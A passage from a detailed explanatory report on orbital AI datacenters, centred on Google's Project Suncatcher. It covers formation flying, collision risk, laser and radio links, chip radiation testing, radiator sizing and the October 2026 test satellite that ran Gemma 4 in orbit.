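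Two MIT researchers, Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), point out in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* that the example also wastes space. They fit 367 satellites into the same one-kilometer radius with the same minimum spacing of 100 meters. Their formation lies in a plane tilted 60 degrees from the orbit, where each satellite circles the center instead of following an ellipse. The group turns like a rigid wheel, so each satellite keeps the same neighbors at the same distances, which should make the lasers easier to run. Google's researchers had said they chose a square grid mostly because it was simpler to describe, so this is more an improvement to their plan than an objection.

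### When a satellite fails

A dead satellite would not immediately hit another one, because its path needs no thrust, but it could no longer correct errors in that path. If it began to tumble, it would experience different air resistance than its neighbors and slowly change altitude. The operator might have only hours or days to move the others out of the way, and the maneuvers would use propellant and could interrupt the laser links.

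The satellites would also be large. Turyshev's estimate of solar panel area implies that a satellite delivering 100 kilowatts to its chips would need about 560 square meters of panels, or a square 24 meters on a side. If two such satellites flew with their centers 100 meters apart, the gap between them would be about 75 meters.

Google's example is riskier in one respect because all 81 satellites share a plane, so one that drifts forward or backward can cross the paths of the others. The researchers suggest that a small sideways swing in each orbit could make the formation safer. Wider spacing would also help, but doubling the distance between satellites halves the bandwidth available from parallel beams.

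Losing a satellite is less serious for the computing itself, since the operator can shift its work to the others. But van Berkel notes that traffic would have to take longer routes around the gap in the network.

A collision with space debris could do much more damage. Van Berkel warns that fragments from one satellite could destroy its neighbors, whose fragments could then hit others. Flying the satellites close together makes the links fast, but it also makes it easier for one accident to destroy a whole cluster. Several small clusters flying far apart would limit the loss, but it would be hard to spread a training run across them.

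### The link to the ground

Google plans to use radio between its first satellites and the ground. Radio passes through clouds, but the available spectrum limits a link to between a few and about 10 Gbps, according to Xinhua's *China's satellite networks gain new high-speed communication solution* (2026). Lasers are much faster in clear weather, but clouds block them and turbulent air bends and scatters the beam. An operator would therefore need ground stations in several places to have a good chance of clear sky over one.

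Google's researchers say a NASA experiment leads this field. NASA reported that a satellite about the size of two cereal boxes sent data to a station in Southern California at 200 Gbps on April 28, 2023. The satellite passed over the station twice a day. At full speed, it could send 9 terabytes in a six-minute pass.

That still appears to be the record for a link from orbit. A Chinese satellite sent data to a ground station on the Pamir Plateau at 120 Gbps, according to the Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026). Its longest contact lasted 108 seconds and delivered about 1.6 terabytes. More than 93% of attempts to set up the link succeeded.

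Researchers have sent data faster only between points on the ground. A German team reached 13.16 Tbps over 10.45 kilometers in 2019, using large laboratory equipment. On December 2, 2026, the Chinese institute announced a 1 Tbps test that had run for hours without errors in strong turbulence. Jiang (2026), in *China posts highest data rate in ground-based laser communication test*, makes clear that both ends were on the ground, though some of the coverage could give the impression that a satellite was involved. 高 (2026), in *面向6G 我国完成国内激光通信最高速率无线实验验证*, reports that nobody yet has a mature design for a terabit link between a satellite and the ground.

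The slower links may be enough for text. A token takes up about four bytes, so a user who receives 100 tokens per second needs only about 3,200 bits per second. Before any overhead, one 10 Gbps radio link could serve about three million of these users. A training set of ten trillion tokens, around 40 terabytes, would take only about nine hours to send at that speed. Video and satellite images require much more data, so the ground link could become the main limit for them.

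Users would also experience some delay because the dawn-dusk orbit is often far from them. Troch and colleagues calculate a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit, with another satellite network relaying the signal. For a user near the equator at noon or midnight, it rises to about 80 milliseconds through the relay network or 150 through a ground station and fiber. These delays wouldn't matter in a chat, but an AI agent that makes 100 calls in a row to software on the ground would spend about 8 seconds waiting for signals through the relay.

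### Training compared with answering questions

Van Berkel's example of training in orbit assumes 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, with laser links only to their nearest neighbors. At 100 Gbps per link, the 12 terabytes for each batch would take 1.2 seconds to cross a cube-shaped formation and 5.3 seconds to cross a flat one. The chips need 3 milliseconds for their arithmetic, so training would run roughly 400 to 1,800 times slower than on the ground. With Google's planned 10 Tbps links, it would still be about 4 to 18 times slower.

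A cluster of Google's size would do better, because its links would have less computing power to supply with data. If 81 of these satellites formed a 9-by-9 grid with 10 Tbps links, then under the same model each batch would take 0.3 seconds of arithmetic and about 0.5 seconds of communication, which is slow but tolerable. But such a cluster would use only about 8 megawatts, while van Berkel notes that the largest training runs already use tens of megawatts and that the figure more than doubles every year.

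The result also depends on how the network is laid out. Data centers on the ground use layers of switches that give any two racks a fast path to each other. Pénot and Balakrishnan found that their formations have enough clear lines of sight to copy this arrangement if some satellites act as switches instead of computers. Van Berkel considers a similar layout but still thinks that training the largest models competitively in orbit is unlikely even within ten years.

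Changes in training methods could weaken that conclusion. Google's researchers cite DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. If satellites could exchange data a hundred times less often without making the model worse, most of the delay in van Berkel's example would disappear with 10 Tbps links. How well this works across thousands of groups is uncertain.

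Inference, or answering questions, is much easier to do in orbit. Van Berkel estimates that a service based on a trillion-parameter model needs only a handful of racks, and expects more efficient chips to let it fit on one satellite. The chips' memory speed would then be the main limit, and the links between satellites would hardly matter.

Larger models may still need several satellites, and Troch and colleagues studied two ways to divide the work. In one, a satellite processes the user's prompt and sends its intermediate results to another satellite, which generates the answer. The transfer is between 3 and 13 gigabytes for the prompts they tested, but it happens only once per question. It takes up 4 to 6% of the wait for the first token at 800 Gbps, the speed of Google's bench test, and 24 to 31% at 100 Gbps. The satellites can be 1,000 kilometers apart, because that distance adds only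 about 3 milliseconds.

The other method divides every layer of the model between two satellites, which must exchange small amounts of data twice per layer for each token, so distance matters much more. With Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model with 94 layers, satellites 100 kilometers apart would spend 63 milliseconds per token just waiting for light to travel between them, which would limit each user to 16 tokens per second. To reach 100 tokens per second while spending no more than a tenth of the time on communication, satellites with 800 Gbps links would have to be within 1 to 3 kilometers of each other. In a formation as tight as Google's, 100 to 400 Gbps would be enough.

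| Work | Data exchanged between satellites | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answering on a single satellite | None | No formation |
| Reading the prompt and writing the answer on different satellites | 3–13 GB, once per question | Fast links, up to 1,000 km apart |
| Dividing each layer of the model | Small amounts, twice per layer for every token | Satellites within about 1–3 km |
| Training a trillion-parameter model | About 12 TB per batch | Close formation and 10 Tbps or more |

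Li and colleagues also expect training to stay on the ground in the near term, partly because links between satellites come and go as the satellites move. This is less of a problem for a formation in which satellites keep the same neighbors.

If orbital data centers mostly answer questions, Google may not need such a tight formation for much of the work. SpaceX plans to do the computing within each satellite and send the results to Earth through Starlink, which avoids most of the collision risk described above. Google's design is better when a model is too large for one satellite, or if Google eventually wants to train models in orbit.

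## Radiation, heat and repair

The chips in an orbital data center have to work under constant radiation, with no air to cool them and no technicians to replace the ones that fail, whether the satellites fly in formation or alone. Google's tests suggest that its chips can survive five years of radiation in orbit, but would make enough errors to complicate training. Cooling the chips requires large radiators but no new physics. Being unable to replace failed chips may cost more than dealing with radiation or cooling, because each failed chip also leaves its share of the solar panels and radiators unused.

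### Two kinds of radiation damage

Most of the radiation in Google's orbit comes from fast protons and from cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from deep space. The orbit passes near the poles, where Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites* points out.

Some radiation damage builds up over years, as particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers and its transistors switch more slowly and leak more current. The chip may then have to run at a lower speed, or it may fail because it needs more power or cooling than the satellite can provide. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation a chip absorbs, called the total ionizing dose, in rad. One rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

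A single particle can also cause an instant fault, even in a new chip. If it flips a stored bit or disturbs a calculation, the chip may produce a wrong result but is not permanently damaged. In a latch-up, which is more serious, the particle opens a path for current that stays open until the power is turned off, and the current can burn out part of the chip.

In taranis.ie's *Datacenters in space are a terrible, horrible, no good idea*, a former NASA engineer with a doctorate in space electronics argues that AI chips are the worst possible candidates for orbit because radiation easily disrupts their tiny transistors and more particles hit their large surface. Processors designed for space have larger transistors and protective circuits, but they perform about as well as an ordinary processor from 2005.

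### Google's proton-beam test

To test how radiation affects an AI chip, Google exposed its Trillium TPU and the server that controls it to a 67 MeV (million electronvolt) proton beam at the University of California, Davis. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the results as the first published for a chip of this kind.

Google researchers estimate that a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rad a year in the planned orbit, or 750 rad in five years. The test beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so at full strength it could give a chip the five-year dose in 45 seconds. During irradiation, the TPU ran memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a complete AI model.

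The high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, was the part most sensitive to dose. It began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the expected dose. All the other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the experiment, which a chip would take a century to absorb at 150 rad a year. The researchers attributed no permanent failure to dose.

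Only one chip was tested up to 15,000 rad, so the result provides little evidence of how much chips vary. But the margin is so wide that accumulated dose is unlikely to end a five-year mission.

### How often a chip would make mistakes

Single-particle errors were much more common. The TPU produced one silent error, a wrong result that the hardware did not report, for every 14 to 20 rad, depending on the software. Using 17 rad as the average gives:

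*150 rad per year ÷ 17 rad per error ≈ 9 errors per chip per year*

A chip that answers one query a second handles almost 32 million a year, so radiation would cause about one wrong answer in every 3.5 million. Google's researchers estimate the rate at roughly one in 3 million and consider that probably acceptable for inference.

That assumes each error spoils only one answer. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a fault that lasted longer. The researchers put a different AI accelerator in a proton beam and had it classify ten images repeatedly. After one fault, it gave the same kind of wrong answer 39 times in a row, at normal speed, while the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. If every silent error on a TPU lasted that long, about one answer in 90,000 would be wrong. The accelerator ran on a reprogrammable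 chip that differs greatly from a TPU, so this figure illustrates a possible risk rather than predicting a TPU's error rate.

Training is harder because it uses so many chips at once. A run on 10,000 chips would have about 88,000 silent errors a year, or one every six minutes. Because the chips average their results, one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model. Many errors would be too small to matter, and Forethought suggests that later training could correct others. But a serious error could be saved in a checkpoint, the copy of the model that engineers use to restart a run. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

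The beam also caused faults that the system did notice:

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Faults per year | With 10,000 chips, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 17 rad | 9 per chip | 6 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip | 15 minutes |
| TPU system crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip | 29 hours |
| Host server crash | about 210 rad | 0.7 per server | 5 hours |

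The last row combines Google's figures for the server's processor and its memory, and assumes that each server controls four TPUs.

Uncorrectable memory errors would be the most common cause of interruptions to training. The memory can repair a single flipped bit, but it can only report more serious errors, and the program then stops. In training, one such failure can disrupt the whole system, as Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* explains.

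At the error rate in Google's test, 16,384 TPUs in orbit would have about 150 uncorrectable memory errors a day. A Meta cluster with the same number of GPUs on the ground had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about eight a day.

Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU per year and does not expect radiation to be a problem, even for training. Google's measured rate implies 3.4, at least 34 times as many. The chips are different, but a measurement on a real AI accelerator is better evidence than a general estimate.

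### Protecting the chips

Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let memory detect and repair corrupted data. Forethought says ordinary codes add about 12.5% to the memory needed, and stronger ones that can survive the loss of a whole memory device add tens of percent. Stronger codes could greatly reduce the number of interruptions but would do much less about silent errors, because most of those, according to Google's researchers, come from the TPU's logic and the small memory built into it.

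An operator could catch wrong calculations by running everything on two chips and comparing the results, but this would halve the useful computing. With three chips, the operator could use the majority answer when one chip is faulty, but this would take up two thirds of the capacity. Sending each chip an occasional question with a known answer would use much less computing. This could catch a lasting fault like the one that produced 39 wrong answers, but would miss most one-off errors. For inference, the operator can also reload the model regularly from a clean copy.

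Training runs can restart from checkpoints. If a run on 10,000 chips saved a checkpoint every five minutes, it would lose an average of two and a half minutes of work each time a memory error stopped it. If errors stopped it every 15 minutes, it would spend about a sixth of its time repeating work, plus time to save and restart. That would slow training considerably but not make it impossible.

Shielding offers limited protection. Google's estimate already includes 10 millimeters of aluminum, which weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. The most energetic cosmic rays pass through far thicker metal, and according to taranis.ie, a particle hitting a shield can release a shower of others, causing several faults at once. Making the cooling system part of the shield can save weight. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes running cooling water through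 an aluminum housing a few centimeters thick around the electronics.

### What a proton beam does not reproduce

A satellite would encounter conditions that were missing from the test:

- Heavy cosmic-ray nuclei leave much denser trails of charge than protons do, so they are more likely to cause latch-up. Google's result for accumulated dose does not show how often that would happen.
- Radiation in orbit is uneven. A satellite meets more of it near the poles and during solar storms, so errors would come in bursts instead of one every six minutes.
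- The beam compressed years of dose into minutes or hours. Slow damage can develop differently over a real mission.
- The chip had not gone through a launch or spent years in a vacuum. Vibration can weaken solder and connectors without causing an immediate failure.

The results may also not apply to newer chips. Google's researchers note that each generation of chips used to be less sensitive to single particles than the last, but that this trend has ended with the smallest transistors. Google would therefore have to test each new TPU.

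The taranis.ie argument is therefore half right. The test gives no sign that radiation would quickly wear out an ordinary AI chip, but such a chip does make frequent errors that software has to handle.

### How a satellite gets rid of heat

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. A data center on the ground transfers that heat to air or water. A satellite has to send it away as infrared light, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

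*P = εσAT⁴*

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates heat relative to a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1.

At 60°C, or 333 kelvins, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square meter. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds at most about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter, so a 100-kilowatt rack of chips needs at least 80 square meters of panel.

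Because temperature enters to the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of two-sided panel | Panel needed for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0.75 kW | 133 m² |
| 40°C | 0.98 kW | 102 m² |
| 60°C | 1.26 kW | 80 m² |
| 80°C | 1.59 kW | 63 m² |

Heat flows from the chips to the radiator only if the radiator is cooler, so the chips limit how hot the radiator can run. According to Forethought, modern chips start slowing themselves down at about 83 to 85°C, and liquid coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, which makes 40 to 60°C the practical maximum for the coolant. A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but Forethought thinks the benefit would not justify the extra equipment.

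The real radiator has to be larger than the table shows, because it also absorbs heat. Direct sunlight brings 1,361 watts per square meter, so engineers would keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun. This is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the Sun stays on roughly the same side of the satellite. But the radiator would still absorb sunlight reflected by the Earth and infrared light the Earth emits. Turyshev calculates that if a radiator absorbs a fifth as much heat as it emits, it has to be 25% larger, and if it absorbs two fifths as much, 67% larger.

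Other satellites can get in the way too. Google's researchers warn that in a dense formation, one satellite could block the heat leaving another.

### Prohibitive, or a matter of mass?

Critics often point to the International Space Station. The taranis.ie post describes a station cooling system that sheds 16 kilowatts through a 42.5-square-meter panel. At that rate, 200 GPUs using a kilowatt each would need 531 square meters of radiator. The post calls this 2.6 times the size of the solar array that would power them, but it gives the array's area as 2,500 square meters, which would make the radiator only about a fifth as large as the array.

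SpaceX plans a much smaller radiator. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* reports that AI1, the company's planned computing satellite, would have up to 110 square meters of liquid-cooled radiators for chips that use 120 kilowatts on average. It contrasts this with the Space Station, which it says sheds 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters. BCG estimates about 400 square meters for a 100-kilowatt satellite. Scaling all of these to 100 kilowatts of computing or heat shows how widely they differ:

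| Design or estimate | Radiator area for 100 kW |
|---|---|
| Space Station, from Tom's Hardware's figures | 603 m² |
| BCG | 400 m² |
| *Tether-Based Architecture* | 300 m² |
| Space Station, from taranis.ie's figures | 266 m² |
| Turyshev | 250 m² |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 92 m² |
| Ideal two-sided panel at 60°C | 80 m² |

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Turyshev's formula uses the radiating surface, so a panel that worked equally well on both sides would need an area of only 125 square meters. His figure also includes heat from pumps, power converters and other equipment, and heat the radiator absorbs.

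Temperature explains much of the rest. Forethought notes that the Space Station's ammonia coolant leaves the radiators at about −40°C, while a computing satellite could run its radiators at 20 to 40°C and shed 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter. BCG's 400 square meters would be enough even at about −50°C if the panel radiated from both sides and absorbed no heat. BCG is therefore either allowing for a lot of absorbed heat or scaling up from existing space radiators.

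AI1's radiator looks physically possible but leaves little room for error. If its panels measure 110 square meters on each side and radiate from both, they would have to be at about 48°C to shed 120 kilowatts and 67°C to shed the satellite's peak of 150 kilowatts, not counting any heat they absorb. If 110 square meters is the total for both sides, the panels would have to average about 109°C to shed 120 kilowatts, which is too hot for the chips.

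SpaceX's *STARMIND* promises to cut cooling power tenfold compared with data centers on the ground. That is plausible, since a radiator needs no fans or chillers, but the saving is modest. Forethought estimates that Google and Meta use only 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling.

Musk answered critics in March by saying it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", citing more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. Those satellites are limited evidence for AI1, because a Starlink v2 mini produces at most about 28 kilowatts by Google's estimate, less than a quarter of AI1's average computing load.

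Forethought makes a stronger case that cooling is mainly a matter of mass. It puts the Space Station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 100 kilowatts would take 7.7 tonnes of radiators. That is more than Turyshev's highest estimate for an entire 100-kilowatt satellite. Carbon-composite panels that NASA has tested on the ground imply about 90 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the mass to 1.1 tonnes. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fiber panels with fluid loops could reach 175 watts per kilogram, or about 570 kilograms in total. The tether design has a more optimistic figure of about 400 watts per kilogram, based on a panel of about five kilograms that sheds two kilowatts.

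Forethought estimates that radiators would make up about 13% of a satellite's mass and 4.5% of its total cost in the most cautious of its three scenarios. In its worst case, with no improvement on the 1990s design, they would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on the ground. That estimate may be too low, because at 13 watts per kilogram, launching the radiators would cost about $19 billion at that price. Forethought presumably assumes that the old panels would run warmer.

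The engineers who call cooling prohibitive are wrong about the physics. But cooling the data centers cheaply depends on lightweight panels that have not yet been proven in flight.

Small particles of debris and dust in orbit can puncture a radiator's coolant loop, and the risk grows quickly with area. Under Turyshev's model, if 100 square meters of radiator have a 90% chance of getting through a mission without a puncture, 2,500 square meters have only a 7% chance. Large radiators therefore need many separate loops with valves between them, which add weight.

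A coolant leak would also give the satellite little time to react. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that a 25-kilogram module drawing five kilowatts would warm by 0.4 degrees a second without coolant. It would use up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute, so the hardware has to cut the power automatically.

Google prefers to avoid pumps, so its design uses heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, carrying heat without moving parts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that the test satellite Google launched in October 2026 can run its chips for only 15 minutes before they have to cool down. Li and colleagues similarly found, in data from a Chinese university satellite, that heat and available energy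 determined how much computing the satellite could do.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes doing without a separate radiator by spreading the chips across the solar panels, so that the same sheet collects sunlight and sheds heat. A solar panel already has to shed most of the sunlight it absorbs as heat. The chips would add only the energy that the cells had turned into electricity.

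By the same formula, a panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both sides would settle at about 58°C, just cool enough for the chips. But the chips would be far apart, which suits inference better than training. Google's researchers also expect computing, radiator and power to merge into one design eventually.

### Chips that nobody can replace

Google's technicians replace failed TPUs by hand, which costs little on the ground but is impractical in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of computing capacity fails each year, a figure that comes from the Meta cluster. Meta's 419 failures would amount to about 17% a year, so the 9% presumably excludes faults that did not permanently disable a chip. The rate in orbit could be lower because there is no dust or humidity, or higher because of radiation and the stress of launch.

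If 9% of the working chips failed each year, 62% would still work after five years, and the average over that time would be about 80%. An operator could offset the average loss by launching about 25% more capacity at the start. Keeping full capacity until the last day would take 60% more. Forethought's 38% surcharge on everything except the chips falls between the two.

Google's researchers call spare capacity the simplest solution. Spare chips on the same satellite would be more efficient than spare satellites, because a chip kept off until another failed could use the failed chip's share of the solar panels and radiators. At a failure rate of 9% a year, covering five years of failures would require about 45% more chips. A company running a data center on the ground would need a similar number of replacements, but it could buy newer models as chips failed. For a data center in orbit, it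 would have to pay for all the spares in advance, and chips are already the largest cost.

Robots might eventually do the repairs. Turyshev's one-megawatt design has ten 100-kilowatt satellites, one spare satellite, and 200 removable five-kilowatt computing modules. He estimates about 70 unplanned and 323 to 349 planned replacements a year, or more than one a day in total. The connectors, robots and spare parts would add 5 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

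The robots would also have to be extremely reliable. Turyshev's target is for at most one job in a thousand to need outside help. Even at that rate, a one-gigawatt fleet would have about 400 such cases a year. These are design targets, not results from working machines. Forethought expects operators to accept the loss of failed satellites and launch replacements rather than repair them.

### Chips that age before the satellite

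Turyshev's design includes more planned replacements than repairs, partly because computing hardware becomes outdated before it wears out. He expects operators to replace this hardware every three to five years, while the rest of the satellite could last 10 to 15.

Replacing whole satellites is simple but requires launching more mass. If a 100-kilowatt satellite weighs five tonnes and lasts four years, one megawatt of computing needs 12.5 tonnes of new satellites a year. Replacing only the computing modules would take 1.25 tonnes. Google assumes a five-year life, which avoids the need for repair robots but means throwing away solar panels and radiators that might have worked for another decade.

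A longer-lived satellite would save on launches but leave Google with old chips. If new chips do 20% more work per kilowatt each year, a five-year-old chip does 40% as much work as a new one using the same power. On the ground, that is a good reason to replace it. In orbit, the owner has already paid for the power and cooling and cannot use them for anything else, so keeping an old chip running makes sense as long as its output is worth more than the cost of operating the satellite.

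## The test satellite launched in October 2026

Google began testing TPUs in space on October 1, 2026, when SpaceX launched a satellite carrying four of them. By the end of the month, one chip had run Google's Gemma 4 model, and the satellite had sent the model's answer, a haiku, to the ground. The flight shows that a TPU can survive a launch and work in orbit, at least briefly. It will reveal much less about how often radiation causes errors, because the chips run only for short periods, and it cannot test laser links between satellites.

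### A refrigerator with four TPUs

Google calls the satellite MVP, presumably for "minimum viable product". It is about the size of a refrigerator and launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on SpaceX's Transporter-18 rideshare. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) gives its altitude as 800 kilometers, 150 kilometers higher than in Google's design. Its solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time.

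Those panels supply up to one kilowatt. According to Stanciuc's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (2026), that is enough to run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) gives 15 minutes and attributes the limit to heat. Power could limit how many chips run at once, while heat limits how long they run. Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests that a working chip uses more power than the panels can spare.

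Layers of conductive material and heat pipes carry heat from the chips to a radiator. Information Age reports that such radiators can shed around 300 watts per square meter. At that rate, continuously shedding a kilowatt would take 3.3 square meters of radiator. Google instead lets heat build up during a run and then lets the chips cool. Even so, Travis Beals, who leads the project, told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite.

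### Planet's role and the change of plan

Google built the satellite with Planet, which operates more than 200 satellites. After the launch, Planet was responsible for getting the spacecraft running so that Google could switch on the TPUs.

The two companies' original plan was more ambitious. In November 2025 they announced two satellites for early 2027, each with four TPUs, according to Semafor's *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space*. Planet would base them on Owl, its new satellite model, and give them larger solar panels, according to de Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*. As late as April, Rogelberg (2026) still gave 2027 as the year of the first launch.

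Google then added an earlier flight. To save time, it put its chips in a ready-made Planet satellite, according to New York Times reporting that Maxwell relays. The two satellites scheduled for 2027 remained in the plan, bringing the total to three.

The ready-made satellite got TPUs into orbit at least three months sooner, but it is probably also why there is so little power. The early start lets Google change the 2027 satellites if something goes wrong on this one. But Google will have to finish their design before it has all the results, because the mission is meant to last about a year, until October 2027.

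### What a year in orbit can test

Google put the satellite and its chips through several tests on the ground, and the flight can check each of them:

| Test on the ground | What Google can check in orbit | What would contradict the ground test |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking the satellite in three directions | Whether the chips start and keep working | Chips or connections that fail early |
| Running it in a thermal vacuum chamber | How fast the chips heat up and cool down | Higher temperatures or slower cooling than expected |
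| Proton beam, total dose | Whether the chips slow down or use more power over the year | Memory problems well below 2,000 rad |
| Proton beam, single particles | Wrong answers, memory errors and crashes | Many more faults than the beam test implies |

The launch lasts about ten minutes. It subjects the satellite to as much as 10 times the force of gravity and individual parts to 50 to 100 times, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. At least one TPU still worked afterward. A weakened solder joint could still fail months later, especially because the chips heat up and cool down so often. If Google ran a chip on every orbit, the chip would go through about 5,200 of these cycles in a year. In this respect the test is harsher than operating in a real orbital data center, where the chips would stay at a steadier temperature.

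The flight is a weak test of accumulated radiation. Google estimates that a chip would absorb about 150 rad in a year in the planned orbit, and the memory in the beam test showed no irregularities until 2,000 rad. Problems within the year would therefore be a serious warning, but a year without them would prove little about a five-year mission. Unlike the high-dose beam test, the flight lets Google compare four chips. Google also has reason to check its assumptions about shielding. Maxwell reports that the company repeated some of the radiation tests after discovering that the original setup had shielded the chip more than a satellite would.

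Errors from single particles are harder to measure than they might seem, because a chip can make them only while it is running. Suppose Google runs one TPU for 15 minutes on every orbit. At 800 kilometers an orbit takes about 101 minutes, so the chips would work for a combined 1,300 hours in a year, or 15% of the time. The beam test implied about nine silent errors per chip in a year of constant use. The flight would then produce:

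*0.15 years × 9 errors per year ≈ 1.3 silent errors*

If the true average is 1.3 errors, there is still a 27% chance of seeing none, so a clean record would not confirm Google's estimate. Ten errors would be strong evidence that the beam test had missed something. The actual number could be higher because the satellite flies above the planned altitude and may have thinner shielding. According to TechCrunch, as relayed by Maxwell, Google's tests suggest about one error in a million operations during inference, three times the rate in the November 2025 paper.

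The flight also exposes the chips to heavy cosmic-ray nuclei, which could cause latch-up and were absent from the proton beam. Google would learn more from a single burned-out TPU than from a year without incident. Even if it saw no latch-ups in 1,300 hours, the true rate could be as high as 20 per chip per year at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The haiku

Checking the satellite's systems took about three weeks. The team powered up the host computer and the TPUs and ran some early machine-learning tests, according to EconoTimes' *Google’s Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (2026). Then, while the satellite was in contact with a ground station, the team prompted Gemma 4, an open model, to write a haiku about being in space.

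The satellite transmitted the answer, a poem, as it passed over Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. A ground station that far north can communicate with a satellite in polar orbit on nearly every orbit. The poem read: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

The team then asked for limericks and a technical report on the satellite's own systems. A Google spokesperson said the satellite was working normally.

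To produce the haiku, the satellite had to receive the prompt, start a TPU, run the model and keep the chip cool enough to finish. This is useful evidence that the hardware survived the launch and that its parts work together, but it reveals little about the effects of radiation. A haiku has no single right answer, so the model could make a calculation error and still write an acceptable one. To detect such errors, Google needs to run calculations whose results it already knows. When Google announced the haiku on October 30, it had not yet carried out its main heat and radiation tests.

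One chip running for a few minutes cannot confirm "the viability of running large-scale AI data centres in space", although Information Age wrote that Google had done so.

### Earlier AI in orbit

Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls the haiku the "first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". The claim appears to be correct, but it is very narrow, because TPUs are Google's own chips. Several satellites had already run AI in orbit:

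| Satellite | When | Chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 | Before Suncatcher's announcement | Not a data center chip | A filter for cloudy pictures |
| Starcloud's first satellite | Launched November 2025 | Nvidia H100 | A version of Gemma |
| Loft Orbital's YAM-9 | April 2026 | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Gemma 3 |
| Google's MVP | October 2026 | Google TPU | Gemma 4 |

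Starcloud is the main challenge to any broader claim, because its satellite launched eleven months before Google's and carried an H100, an Nvidia data center GPU. NPR reports that the satellite ran a version of Gemini, while Information Age names Gemma. Gemma is much more likely, since Google lets others download it but does not release Gemini's parameters.

YAM-9 has a much smaller chip, designed for robots and other machines that have to save power. In *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time*, Barrientos describes how the satellite uses Gemma to sort pictures of the Earth on board, so that only the useful results have to be sent down.

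Google was not the first to run a data center chip or Gemma in orbit. Its flight is still worth making because running an H100 in orbit provides little evidence of how often a TPU would fail there.

### What one satellite cannot show

A single satellite cannot test formation flying or laser links between satellites. Because only one TPU runs at a time, the mission also cannot test how chips on the same satellite would work together, as they must for training.

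The satellite also cannot show that the chips could run continuously. A TPU that runs for 15 minutes of each orbit is idle for the other 86. To run it continuously, Google would need more solar power and larger radiators, which it has not yet tested in space.

Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proven much of the technology. He considers heat a major difficulty, because every extra watt of computing puts more heat into a confined space. The short runs on Google's satellite support his point.

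Lucia also expects maintenance to be 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex as on the ground, so "there has to be a big payoff". That is a rough guess, and operators could avoid much of the difficulty by carrying spare chips instead of making repairs. Google's satellite has spares because three of its four TPUs are always off, but a commercial operator could hardly afford to leave that many idle.

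Jeff Thornburg, chief executive of Portal Space Systems, is more concerned about launch. Before Google's flight, he told Fortune that orbital data centers would need large, heavy solar arrays that would be expensive to launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A one-kilowatt satellite is too small to test this, because supplying one gigawatt would take a million of them.

The mission will provide little information about overall costs because Google used a ready-made satellite on a shared rocket, while a full system would need many custom satellites. Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in space to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years. He added that proving the technology would be of little use if the cost never fell enough to be practical.

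Some researchers also question whether the environmental benefits would outweigh the emissions from launching large numbers of satellites and bringing them back down, according to Maxwell. Satellites burn up when they re-enter the atmosphere, which could add pollution.

### The pair planned for 2027

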